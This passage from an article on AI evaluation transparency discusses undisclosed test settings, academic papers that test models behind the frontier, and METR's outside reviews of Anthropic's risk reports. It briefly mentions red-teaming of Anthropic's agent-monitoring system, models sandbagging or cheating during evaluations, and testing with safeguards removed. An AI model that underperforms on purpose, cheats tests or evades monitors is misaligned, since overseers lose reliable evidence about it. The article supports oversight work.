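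Other evidence is less encouraging. Most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited in *Frontier Lag*. System cards may well have become longer and more detailed on some tests, but the number of settings a reader needs to know may have grown faster.

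### The same problem in academic papers

Outsiders may turn to academic studies for an independent view, but these often omit more basic details. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law and education. They then used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare each tested model with the best one available at the time.

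The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by roughly four points a year. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on or off. Yet the researchers estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. When a policymaker reads that AI fails at some task, the result may therefore come from a small model with reasoning switched off.

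The size of the gap is less certain than the figures suggest, because most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any study, and they point out that testing a model behind the frontier doesn't make a study's findings wrong, since a better model might have failed too.

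Small omissions can add up. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the test captures about 63% of what the model could do (0.95 to the ninth power). The researchers caution that settings interact in practice, and one can partly make up for another.

### How much should developers disclose?

Developers have some good reasons for withholding details. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public, or preserve people's privacy. A fine-tuning recipe that doubled a model's score on a pathogen test would be useful to people who want to misuse pathogens. Published test questions can also end up in training data, and a model trained on them may recognise the test.

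But these reasons apply much more to methods and questions than to quantities. Disclosing that a company tried each challenge 30 times with ten million tokens tells readers a great deal while giving an attacker almost no useful information. Commercial secrecy is a slightly better argument, since unusual spending on one test might hint at what worries the company. However, customers can already work out what a given number of tokens costs, so publishing a budget at list prices reveals little about how the model works.

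When Anthropic endorsed California's bill, it argued that the law should make developers give more detail about their tests. A requirement would also be fairer, because while disclosure is voluntary, a company that says it tried each task only five times looks worse than one that doesn't give the number.

The Frontier Model Forum lists both proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models among the marks of a valid assessment, but the two can conflict. If each developer sets its elicitation budget to match the attackers in its own threat model, nobody can compare the results. A modest budget used by every developer would make the results comparable, but developers may learn little from them about what those attackers could do. Developers could meet both aims by reporting success at several budgets, including one that they all share.

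### What outside testers get to see

When details must stay secret, an independent reviewer can read them on the public's behalf. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. It lists reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and of the automated research section in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. One METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer with only Anthropic's description of the system would probably have missed them.

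METR takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and tokens. Developers therefore can't influence it through fees, though it still depends on them for continued access.

Anthropic has written unusually detailed rules for such reviews. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning and on whether its redactions were reasonable. They may publish their criticism but must not disclose confidential details such as a model's size and cost.

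The policy requires a full review only if Anthropic has redacted so much of a report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions, and only for certain models. The model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic has had METR carry out reviews that the policy didn't require. But neither the public nor METR can insist on a review for a model below those thresholds.

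A good system of outside checks needs both reviews of the developer's report and independent tests of the model. Reviewers have about a month to read the report and write their comments, and following METR's elicitation guidelines would take that long by itself. They can notice that a token budget looks too small, but to find out what a larger one would have shown, they would need longer access and a version of the model without refusals. AISI tested Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers off, which produced new evidence about the model instead of an opinion on OpenAI's evidence.

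### What a report has to state

The 13-item checklist in *Frontier Lag* is for academic papers that test a named model. A result that supports a release decision also has to connect the test to the people who might cause harm. At a minimum, the report should state:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether the developer had removed refusals and other safeguards;
- the attacker the test represents, with that attacker's money, skill and access;
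- the reasoning setting, the token budget per attempt, its cost in dollars, and whether scores were still rising at the limit;
- the number of attempts, whether one success was enough, and whether the model or its user could tell which answer was right;
- the scaffold, tools, internet access and human help;
- any fine-tuning, with the amount and kind of data, or a statement that there was none;
- how many runs ended in refusals, cheating or technical faults, and how the evaluators counted them;
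- the checks for sandbagging, and how often those checks catch it when a model does it on instruction;
- the threshold, the date on which the developer set it, and the margin for later improvements;
- who ran the test, what access they had, and what kinds of detail the published version leaves out.
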